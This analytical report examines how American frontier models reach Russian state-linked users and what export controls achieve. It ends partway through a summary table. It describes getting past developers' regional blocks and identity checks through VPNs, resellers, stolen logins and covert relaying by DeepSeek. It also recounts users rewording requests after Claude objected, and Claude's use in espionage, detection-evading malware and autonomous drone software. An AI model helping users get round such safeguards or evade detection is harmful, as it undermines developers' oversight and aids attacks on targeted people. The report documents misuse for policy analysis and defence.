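# How frontier language models reach Russia and other states, and what export controls have achieved

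## What can spread, by which routes, and what counts as evidence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. It can write software, translate, summarise documents and analyse images, which makes it useful to military staffs as well as law firms. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the leading models and do not offer them to users in Russia. The United States and its allies also restrict sales to Russia, and in part to China, of the specialised chips needed to train and run these models.

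The concern behind both barriers is practical, since criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It is harder to establish whether the barriers keep such tools from a particular government, partly because a model can reach a country in several different forms.

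### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Text passes through layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets the strength of a connection between units. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is nonsense. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual next word, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. For a leading model, this is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then use further, cheaper training to adapt the model to particular tasks and train it to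 refuse some requests.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to compute an answer without changing them. This still takes chips, and "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more of them. But most of the expense was in training, and the result is a set of files. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own machines if those machines are powerful enough.

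Who can use a model therefore depends on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or of a cloud company. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, while the weights stay on the servers. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Some developers let customers adjust a hosted model without giving them the weights, and some published models carry licence terms that limit their use. For anyone trying to control access, though, it matters most whether outsiders have a copy of the weights.

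A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to deny two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It announced the same day that it was switching both off for all customers, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The Commerce Department has since withdrawn the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A developer can cut off an account, a country or all users, but it cannot single out a Russian officer whom it mistakes for a student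 in Istanbul.

A developer cannot switch off a model once its weights are published. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people find published weights, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them and post them elsewhere. The developer cannot force a correction onto those copies, and a user with the necessary skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, and calls for tools that trace harmful models in circulation back to their origin.

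### Five routes and where a government can block them

The simplest way for a state to gain from a foreign model is to use a hosted service. The state receives the model's answers but not the model itself, and only for as long as its account works. It needs no restricted hardware, because the model runs on the developer's chips. A government can restrict access by ordering developers to refuse certain users or by forbidding companies to sell the service to a country at all. Users get around this by faking their location or by using a reseller, which sends their requests to the model through accounts the users don't hold, so the developer sees the reseller rather than the user.

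Downloading open weights gives a state the model itself, permanently. A government that wants to prevent this has to act before publication, for instance by requiring tests or a licence for release. After publication, the main thing it can still control is the hardware on which the model runs. A state that relies on published weights gives up some quality, but not much. Using evidence from before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, and the gap had been narrowing.

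Weights can also spread without the developer's consent, if someone steals them or an insider leaks them. They may belong to a model stronger than any offered to the public. Their protection depends on the developer's own security, including who may copy the files and how well the data centre keeps intruders out. A government can set standards for that security and share intelligence about attackers. Once a copy is abroad, the government can prosecute people but has no reliable way to get the copy back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, so the lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring.

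Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. Someone asks a strong model, the teacher, a large number of questions and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar answers. Researchers have tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples, though those models had already been through their own expensive first stage of training. Because the method needs a teacher, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread existing abilities, even from models whose weights nobody outside the developer has seen. A state can also download a student that a company in another country has trained and published, without doing any distilling itself. The teacher's developer can watch for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts, and a government can require this or help with it. Both have to act while the questioning is going on, because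 afterwards the student is an ordinary file that someone else holds.

The slowest route is to buy chips and train a model at home. In principle, it also gives export controls the most opportunities to work, because chips are physical goods, few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. A government can intervene when the manufacturer sells the chips, when a dealer resells them, and when they cross a border. Renting chips in a foreign data centre requires no shipment to the renter's country, so it needs separate rules.

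In practice, the routes combine. For example, a Russian company could download a Chinese open-weight model that its maker trained partly on an American model's answers, adapt it on smuggled chips, and offer the result to a ministry as a domestic product. Some of the American model's ability would then have reached Russia even if every American block on Russian accounts had worked perfectly.

### Export controls in outline

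An export control usually requires the exporter to get a government licence before shipping, which the government may refuse. In the United States, the most relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify the goods, software and technology that need a licence to leave the country or change hands abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. The bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2019) lists five facts that determine what an exporter has to do: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a weapons project.

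The exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List. A controlled item has a classification number and one or more reasons for control, such as national security. A chart of countries then shows whether those reasons require a licence for the destination. If they do, the exporter needs one unless a written exception applies. Items that are not on the list usually need no licence, but the regulations name persons and companies to whom even everyday goods may need one. The department can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for named exports, without issuing a public rule. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took this form, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

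American export rules still apply to goods after they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a reexport?* defines a re-export as the shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. If a dealer in a third country lawfully buys American chips and resells them to Moscow, the resale can need an American licence even though neither party is American.

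The rules also cover some foreign-made products. In general, a product is covered if parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations. A $100,000 server containing $30,000 of such parts would exceed the general threshold. Certain items have no minimum threshold, and a product can also be covered because its maker used American technology or a plant built on it. A company that breaks the rules risks fines and the loss of its right to receive American exports. These penalties deter an established distributor more than a shell company set up for one shipment.

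The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) fit language models badly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they do not cover software that its owner has made public without restrictions on further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. Hosted models are also hard to control under the EAR, because users receive only the model's answers and the weights do not move. The Bureau of Industry and Security has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that the EAR do not cover, and it is doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review, that a model's reply counts as an export of the model. For Russia, Treasury sanctions, which rest on a separate statute, reach further and already cover certain cloud-based services.

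### Russia's "sovereign" AI

The Russian government says it wants to stop using foreign AI in its most sensitive work. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that state governance, security and law enforcement should rely solely on Russian technology, according to the state news agency TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions* (2025). He said the same of defence in April 2026, but added that Russian developers should make good use of the algorithms that programmers in various countries share, according to TASS's *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*. In July he signed a law that creates the categories of "sovereign" and "national" models and lets the government require their exclusive use in sensitive areas such as its own information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*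 (2026). Practice lags behind this policy. *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, by the Kyiv-based analyst Leonid Sokolov, cites the website of a government AI headquarters in Moscow, which in December 2025 put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. That same month the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers unveiled what it called the country's most powerful AI platform, which has Intel processors and room for up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which American rules bar from export to Russia. The machine's datasheet doesn't show how many of these chips the company has managed to buy. Officials also still use foreign models, and ministries use open-weight ones that they have downloaded.

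### What counts as evidence

Public accounts tend to say that "Russia" or "Russian actors" used a model, but these terms can cover people with very different ties to the state. State-linked users fall into three grades. The closest is a state body, such as a ministry, military unit or security service. The next is a contractor, such as a firm that writes software for the defence ministry, or a state-funded outlet, such as a broadcaster. The loosest is a person in the country who claims ties to the state and has some evidence for the claim. A Russian internet address alone does not make someone a state-linked user. Because "state-linked user" covers all three grades, the term is not very informative unless the grade is also given.

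Reports of what a user did often conflate three questions: whether the user reached the model, whether they used it for state work, and whether it made a difference. Account records can settle the first. The second requires the content of the requests or a document from inside the organisation. The third requires a comparison with what the user would have done otherwise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same idea to open-weight releases, describing "marginal risk" as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A propagandist who translates articles with an American model, when a free Chinese one would have done the job as well, has reached the model and used it for state work but gained almost nothing.

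In November 2026, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, Putin said that more and more citizens, company employees and government officials use AI for work tasks even where their organisation has not adopted it, and that this "shadow" use extends to foreign models. A head of state has little reason to invent something so embarrassing, so his remark is decent evidence that officials use unapproved AI for state work. It is weaker evidence that they use American models, because he named none and the foreign ones could be Chinese. The technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov had been more specific at a meeting with Putin in December 2025. According to Sokolov, he warned that officials' reliance on superior Western models for daily tasks would leak state secrets. Ashmanov campaigns for "digital sovereignty", so he had an interest in making this argument. The two statements make it likely that individual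 officials reached Western models and worked with them, but don't show whether any ministry had arranged it or what anyone gained. The American order of June 2026 is weaker evidence than either statement, because it reflects a fear that Russian military intelligence might use a model and doesn't report that it did.

Some routes also leave much more evidence than others. The developer of a hosted model can keep records of what users ask. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customer data to be retained for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get past the model's safeguards. When a ministry runs a downloaded model on its own server, the developer receives no data. Known cases will therefore skew towards hosted models whatever Russian users prefer, and a shortage of cases involving downloaded or stolen weights is poor evidence that nobody is running them.

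## How users in Russia reach American hosted models despite regional blocks

In 2025 Anthropic restricted its Claude models to customers physically located in supported regions, which do not include Russia. A developer that wants to keep out users in Russia has to infer where each customer is. The internet address a request comes from usually indicates a country. Payment provides another clue, because Anthropic requires a card's billing address to match the card's country of origin. Many services also require a phone number at registration, and its prefix indicates a country.

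Identity checks go further. Anthropic began asking some users for a passport in April 2026, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. As Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains, the user photographs a physical government document and may also have to take a live selfie. A company must give its legal name, address and registration number as well. Most users never meet this check. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its models, the company can demand one when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or of an account operating from a country such as Russia. OpenAI also sometimes asks for government ID to confirm that a user is eligible, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

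Users can get past these checks because each one tests something that usually, but not always, accompanies being in a permitted country. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the developer receives that server's address instead of the user's. Millions of Russians already have a VPN, mostly to get around their own government's censorship, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted over 9 million downloads in March 2026 alone. A payment card identifies the payer, who may not be the user. Even a passport check only identifies the person who took the selfie, and somebody else may use the account later.

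Russian firms can also seek access through subsidiaries in permitted countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that businesses from barred countries were doing this, and excluded any company they own by more than 50 per cent, wherever it operates. A revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* described it as a tightening, but also reported Anthropic's position that the text clarifies existing rules. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* adds that Russian citizenship alone is not a ground for exclusion, so a Russian who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude. The developer therefore has to find out who controls a user's employer.

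### The Russian market for access

Many Russian customers reach American models through an intermediary. By November 2025 the mobile operators MTS, Beeline and Yota were selling their subscribers access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Sostav's *Операторы связи начали предлагать доступ к нейросетям*. Businesses tend to use an aggregator, a company that offers many models through one interface and takes payment in roubles.

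The usual figures for this market come from *Серый доступ к зарубежным ИИ-моделям оценили в 100–150 млн рублей в месяц*, which the business daily Vedomosti published on 5 November 2026. All of them originate with a representative of GPTunneL, itself a large aggregator. According to the representative, almost nobody was selling Russian businesses unofficial access to foreign models through Chinese proxies (intermediary servers run from China) at the end of 2025. By August 2026 there were about 50 such sellers, with a combined turnover of 100 to 150 million roubles a month. Legal aggregators turned over about 700 million roubles that August.

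"Legal" here refers to Russian law. According to GPTunneL in CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026), a legal aggregator obtains access through its own foreign company or a partner's infrastructure, resells it in its own name and pays the taxes due. An unofficial seller may buy from Chinese intermediaries or resell the same subscription many times, and collects the money as a sole trader. Russian law forbids neither product. The government had planned to give itself the power to ban individual foreign models, but dropped this from its AI bill in June 2026. For the American developers, however, a customer in Moscow is in an unsupported region whoever sends the invoice, and Anthropic's policy also covers access through resellers.

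GPTunneL puts the legal aggregators' turnover for January to August at 5 to 6 billion roubles, or 625 to 750 million a month. August's turnover was therefore about average, which is odd for a market that supposedly quadrupled in a year and that GPTunneL expects to double again by December. In July the cloud company Cloud.ru valued the legal market at about 3 billion roubles a year, or 250 million a month, and several firms, including MWS AI, gave similar figures, according to Vedomosti's *Рынок легального корпоративного доступа к ИИ-моделям достиг 3 млрд рублей* (2026). Four months later MWS AI put the segment at about 1 billion roubles a month, excluding big business, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *«Ведомости»: Оборот серого рынка для доступа к ИИ достиг 150 млн рублей*. The definitions may have changed in between. But if estimates of the legal market, whose firms keep books, differ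 by a factor of four, the figure for the unofficial market is accurate to an order of magnitude at most.

GPTunneL also competes with the sellers it was counting, so it gains if customers see them as a large and dangerous part of the market. Some Russian technology firms are also asking the government to cut value added tax on cloud access to models, and they can cite competition from untaxed sellers in support. Some independent evidence supports the reported growth. In July Yelena Semenovskaya, an analyst at Apple Hills Digital, told Vedomosti that a grey market was developing after the American aggregator OpenRouter stopped working in Russia, though she thought it unsuitable for corporate customers. Not all the money is spent on American models, since many legal platforms also sell Chinese open-weight models that they run on their own machines.

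Some of the demand comes from organisations close to the state. UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* lists 2026 tenders from the procurement database Tenderplan. The National Payment Card System, a subsidiary of Russia's central bank, sought subscriptions to Claude and to OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Operator-CRPT, which runs the national product-labelling system, wanted an aggregator to supply Claude along with the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. A company in the group of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank, sought ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. These organisations asked for American models in public documents, so they evidently saw little need to hide their interest. The tenders show that they expected to be able to buy access, but not that anyone supplied it.

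### What the buyer may actually be getting

Unofficial access can cost up to 70 per cent less than the developers charge, and a source at a cloud provider told Vedomosti that Chinese intermediaries often charge a tenth of the full price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, drawing on work by the think tank ChinaTalk, also reports prices of a tenth for Claude in China, where the American developers also refuse service. Resellers who paid full price could not sustain such a discount for long, so they must be cutting their costs or earning money in another way.

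One source of income for intermediaries is their customers' data. The cloud provider's employee said that intermediaries store questions and answers to train their own models, and Anthropic found proxy operators saving exchanges without their users' knowledge and selling them to AI companies. GPTunneL told CNews that a request may pass through three or four intermediaries, any of which could keep a copy. A Russian firm that pastes in its source code or a contract cannot know who holds the text afterwards.

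The seller can also save money by supplying a different model. Ivan Kopylov of MWS AI warned that intermediaries pass off cheaper Chinese models, such as MiniMax or Qwen, as Claude. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group whose customers thought they were buying discounted Claude access. The group sent the customers' requests to another model and installed a program on their computers that stole their real Anthropic logins, which it then sold to other resellers. Where unofficial sellers substitute models, their turnover overstates how much American AI reaches Russia, though nobody has published a measurement of how common this is.

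### How DeepSeek passed Russian defence data to Claude

Conversely, a customer who picks a Chinese model can get an American one. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this to some of its own customers in 2026.

These customers were using DeepSeek's models through a coding harness, a program that passes a model the user's files and instructions and makes the changes it proposes. DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified the harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the independent OpenCode, and tagged those users. It then forwarded selected users' requests to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models, without telling them, and collected the exchanges to train its own models. Anthropic attributes 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek's whole copying campaign. It doesn't say how many were relayed customer requests, or how many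 of those came from Russia.

One of the people whose requests DeepSeek relayed was an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. The requests exposed working login details for a Russian government database to a Chinese company and then to an American one. A harness can send a model whole files from the user's machine, which may be how the requests came to include the login details. Anthropic doesn't say how the database was connected to the internet, so it's unclear whether an outsider could have logged in.

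This is good evidence that a Western model processed Russian defence data, because Anthropic received the requests themselves and did not have to infer their contents from an internet address or account name. The operator had asked for DeepSeek, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware of the relay, so this is not evidence that the agency chose Claude or knew it was involved. Anthropic's description doesn't establish whether the operator worked for the agency or a contractor, or whether anyone at the agency had approved the use of DeepSeek. Anthropic also doesn't say what the task was or whether Claude did it better than DeepSeek's own model would have.

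Anthropic is the only source for the case, and it has a stake in the wider dispute. It lobbies for strict export controls and accuses seven Chinese companies of copying its models, accusations that Beijing has called unfounded, according to Inc. Russia. However, Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the Russian operator, who is a minor detail in that dispute and a slightly embarrassing one for the company, because its model had been answering the requests.

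No check on Russian users could have stopped this, because the operator never tried to open an Anthropic account. The failure was in the block on China, which Chinese developers generally get past through proxy services with large numbers of fraudulent accounts. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, relayed its customers' requests to Anthropic, sending almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. A Russian ministry that allows Chinese hosted models and forbids American ones can therefore end up using an American one.

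### Account blocks and how quickly users return

Enforcement against Russian users became tougher in 2026. In May, several hundred of them lost access to Claude. www1.ru's *The Game is Over* (2026) reports that in the same month resellers' prices for ChatGPT subscriptions rose several times over and the mass resale of accounts almost stopped. Its source is the Telegram news channel Baza, so the evidence is thin, but a price jump is what one would expect if OpenAI had begun to close the resellers' accounts.

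A larger wave of blocks on Claude users began on 1 October. Inc. Russia reported that those blocked included subscribers who paid $200 a month and had connected from the same foreign address for over a year, among them managers at Yandex and Sber, two of Russia's main AI developers. Users in Hong Kong lost accounts at the same time, which suggests a general crackdown on unsupported regions. Yury Brisov, a lawyer quoted in Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль*, called Russians its indirect victims and connected it with Anthropic's preparations to list its shares.

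Users who passed the identity check could still lose their accounts. In a November poll by the blogger Sergei Ris, 50 of the 76 users who had shown Russian documents lost access, against 16 of the 33 who had shown foreign ones, according to Inc. Russia. People who have lost an account are more likely to answer such a poll, so both shares are probably too high, and with groups this small the gap between them could be due to chance. Some people who lose access after verification may be entitled to use the service. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes a Russian living in New Zealand, a supported country, whose account Anthropic suspended for unclear reasons immediately after he verified it with his Russian passport.

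Many users who lose an account open another. Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian company, told Kommersant that one of his employees did this in October and kept working. Resellers return quickly too. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries that Anthropic does not serve and has not named. It also worked with partners to take down the networks carrying the traffic. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks the platform's developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers could still reach Claude. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

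No developer has published how often banned users return. These examples probably make bans look weaker than they are, because threat reports don't include users who give up after a ban. Enforcement also costs the developer money. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules in any way, in Russia or elsewhere, brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to its stock market filing as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

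### Do leaky blocks still raise cost and visibility?

A common defence of such measures is that they need only make access expensive and bring the people who persist to the developer's attention, even if they don't exclude everyone.

Access to American models from a blocked country can cost more or less than access from a permitted one. A Claude account that has already passed the identity check sells for 8,000 to 20,000 roubles in Russia, according to Inc. Russia, and the buyer may lose it at the next check. Legal aggregators keep 10 to 20 per cent of what a request costs, compared with about 5 per cent for OpenRouter. Unofficial sellers undercut the developers' own prices, but their buyers give up confidentiality, reliable service and any assurance about which model is answering. Losing confidentiality is a serious problem for a defence contractor with secrets to protect, but it hardly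 matters to a propagandist translating a text he is about to publish. The blocks therefore most hinder the users that Western governments worry about most, provided those users are careful. The credentials that went through DeepSeek show that at least one such user was careless.

The dates only partly support the idea that the blocks made the unofficial market grow. GPTunneL's figures are for August, before the October wave, and nobody has published a later count. The spring blocks may have pushed customers towards intermediaries, but low prices may have drawn them too, and would attract Russian buyers with or without a block. After October many users switched to OpenAI subscriptions, according to Inc. Russia, so one developer's crackdown may just move customers to a competitor.

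The claim about visibility holds for people with their own accounts. An unusual login or payment can prompt an identity check, and a user who fails it loses the account. Russians doing military drone and procurement work reached Claude through VPNs or rented servers, but Anthropic still found them and closed their accounts. A reseller, however, tends to hide its customers from the provider. One relay account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The login and payment details were the reseller's and did not identify the customers. Users of stolen credentials are even harder to identify, because their requests appear under the rightful owner's name.

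In such cases the developer can rely only on the text of the requests. Anthropic must have learned of the Russian defence data this way, since DeepSeek was the intermediary between it and the operator. But the developer agrees to keep no text for some business customers, and the life-science platform had been using a service covered by such an agreement to hide its customers' requests. If a Russian reseller did the same, an American model could process a ministry's request and leave nothing for the developer to find later.

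## What Russian state-linked users did with hosted American models

In February 2024, in their first disclosure of this kind, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts linked to several governments' hacking groups. One was Forest Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. It had made modest use of OpenAI's models, looking up information on satellite communications and radar imaging and getting help with small programming tasks.

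The cases published in 2026 involve far more work than those published earlier. Most come from Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the rest from OpenAI. Russian users stole government mail, wrote software for attack drones, looked for ways around European trade controls and produced news bulletins. Some of them evidently worked for the Russian state, while others may have had no connection with it. The Russian users in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos.

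### Espionage

The most serious case is an espionage operation that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it catches abusing AI). Anthropic knows one operator as "JackPoterz", a Russian speaker. It considers its findings consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. If that is right, the operators were working for a state body, the closest kind of state link.

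Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the group broke into, probed or planned to attack, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and arms companies. According to Anthropic, the group stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

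The group repeatedly targeted drone technology. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a drone vision system's complete software development kit, the code and tools engineers use to build on the system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and learned its design, parts list and suppliers, as well as some details of an unannounced product.

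The group targeted some people while they were travelling, when they were easier to reach. It hacked at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected guests' traffic through its own servers and tried to install malware on their devices. It was particularly interested in guests connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

Claude helped GTG-20006 at every stage. It researched targets, set up the infrastructure for deceptive emails, ran commands on victims' systems under the operators' direction and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also reworked the group's malicious programs to evade detection. Security products often recognise these programs by features they have seen before, so attackers have to rewrite a program once it becomes known. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether its programs were being detected, then alter and rebuild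 any that were until the detections stopped. People still chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions, but some tasks, such as renewing stolen logins, ran on a schedule without human involvement.

Anthropic concludes that this shifts the burden of each new detection from the attacker back to the defender, "at least in theory". The caution is reasonable because the company gives no figures for how quickly the group evaded new detections or how often it failed.

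The case has unusually good outside support. Microsoft (2026) published its own investigation of the hotel attacks in July, before Anthropic's report, and the security company ReliaQuest had described part of the same activity a week earlier. Microsoft examined the affected networks and the malicious programs. It attributes the attacks to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard because the techniques and choice of victims overlap with that group's. Small details in the Microsoft and Anthropic reports also match. Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found one that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service" and that its operators managed from a "CloudSync Console".

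Microsoft is less specific about the use of AI. It dates the subgroup's AI-supported operations from February 2026 and says AI supported "a significant portion" of the campaign, but it doesn't name a model. Its only stated evidence is a program whose thorough, regular comments suggest that AI may have helped write it. Microsoft also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the two accounts may partly share a source. Microsoft's report strongly supports the existence of the campaign and the link to Russian intelligence, and gives some support to the use of AI. The only evidence that Claude was involved is Anthropic's own account.

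### A drone swarm and a buyer of restricted goods

In mid-May 2026 a group in Russia, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-27005, began using Claude Code to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The group called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". Pilots normally steer drones of this type through an onboard camera, but these were meant to coordinate with one another and attack on their own. A small language model on board would be able to pick targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. The group also trained an image classifier on footage of fighting in Ukraine, using the labels "enemy" and "friendly", and chose a point in Donetsk Oblast as its demonstration target.

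The software ran in simulation, and the group loaded some of it onto development boards, which are circuit boards engineers use to try out a design. Anthropic doesn't mention a flight, and it probably would have if it had known of one, since it describes a test launch in a separate weapons case from Yemen. How well the swarm would have worked in the air is unknown.

On the published evidence, the group belongs to the loosest grade of state-linked users, people with some evidenced ties to the state. Anthropic assesses that it was a small freelance team that took civilian and military work, not a state entity. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic connected with the team were used only for ordinary freelance jobs. The team had ties to a regional university with a federal research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. It also claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence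 and two state-backed technology programmes, which Anthropic could not verify. If the funding was real, the team members were contractors. Press reports have described a stronger connection to the state than Anthropic does.

A second case, GTG-27006, has a firmer link to the Russian state and concerns procurement. The central user described themselves as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, an organisation that engineers equipment. They were looking for German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. They had also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard. For some orders the user cited contracts with Russian government or defence customers, which makes the user a state contractor. Anthropic could not establish the customer for others, such as the magnetometers,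 which the user said were for civilian biomedical work.

Claude found possible intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, worked out how much each would add to the price, and drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian that hid who the goods were for. It also worked with programs that operated a web browser to collect prices for about 40 items per tender. There is little doubt about the purpose, because the user had Claude write briefings for their director that acknowledged European controls blocked direct supply and described a detour through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". Western chips reach Russian drones by similar detours. One order had supposedly shipped already, but Anthropic doesn't report that any restricted item arrived in Russia.

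Anthropic found the drone team while investigating suspected weapons work. It considers procurement much harder to spot, because a request for a quote or a search for a supplier looks like normal business. Anthropic is the only public source for either case.

### State media and covert influence

Propaganda accounts for more of the published cases than any other kind of work. For these cases, both developers also tried to measure the results, using the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which rates an operation from one to six by how far its content spreads. Category One content stays within one community on one platform, and Category Four content has reached mainstream media. An operation can therefore get a high rating because its content appeared on a news site that few people read.

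The operation closest to the state was in the Central African Republic, where the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, had built influence. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Wagner founded and funded in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic connected the user with Politology, a Wagner influence branch that is thought to have come under SVR control in late 2023. Anthropic assesses that the user was Politology's local media coordinator and that the Russian state directed the operation, which puts the user at least in the contractor grade.

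The user gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that read like the work of a local journalist. Claude also wrote employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it scored employees' articles to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the user gave them neutral names and carried on. The user also wanted to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused to name them, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

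Four more accounts, which Anthropic groups as GTG-24015, belonged to people who produced material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news and polling into Russian-language articles, and also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A contractor wrote for Sputnik's Spanish-language service. An employee of a state-owned outlet produced captions and voice-over scripts for live television, partly from material supplied by the SVR and the Defence Ministry. In one of these cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings.

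These users worked for state-funded outlets, so they belong in the same grade as contractors. Anthropic is highly confident that state media published their work. It matched Claude's output to published text, including a word-for-word identical post on Sputnik Africa's X account. Only Anthropic can confirm that Claude wrote the text first, though outsiders can check that such a post exists.

OpenAI's Russian cases have weaker links to the state. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network whose main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Their users had ChatGPT write and translate posts for Rybar's own channels and produce batches of comments that appeared under the names of apparently unrelated people. One user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently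 in Africa. The most ambitious of the user's plans had an annual budget of up to $600,000, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out any of the plans on the ground.

Someone used another account in the same report to write articles about African politics, and a manager sent corrections in Russian. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. It called the operation "No Bell" because one article, meant to annoy Donald Trump's team, proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize.

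The third operation promoted the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute also ranks countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flatters Russia. ChatGPT contributed little. Users in Russia had it write posts and comments advertising the website, while the articles and country reports came from elsewhere.

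The table brings together what Anthropic and OpenAI published about the five operations.

| Operation | Evidenced tie to the Russian state | Model | Measured reach | How the developer found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Lengo Songo | Coordinator for a branch thought to be under SVR control | Claude | Category Four; daily FM broadcasts, no listener figures | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner |
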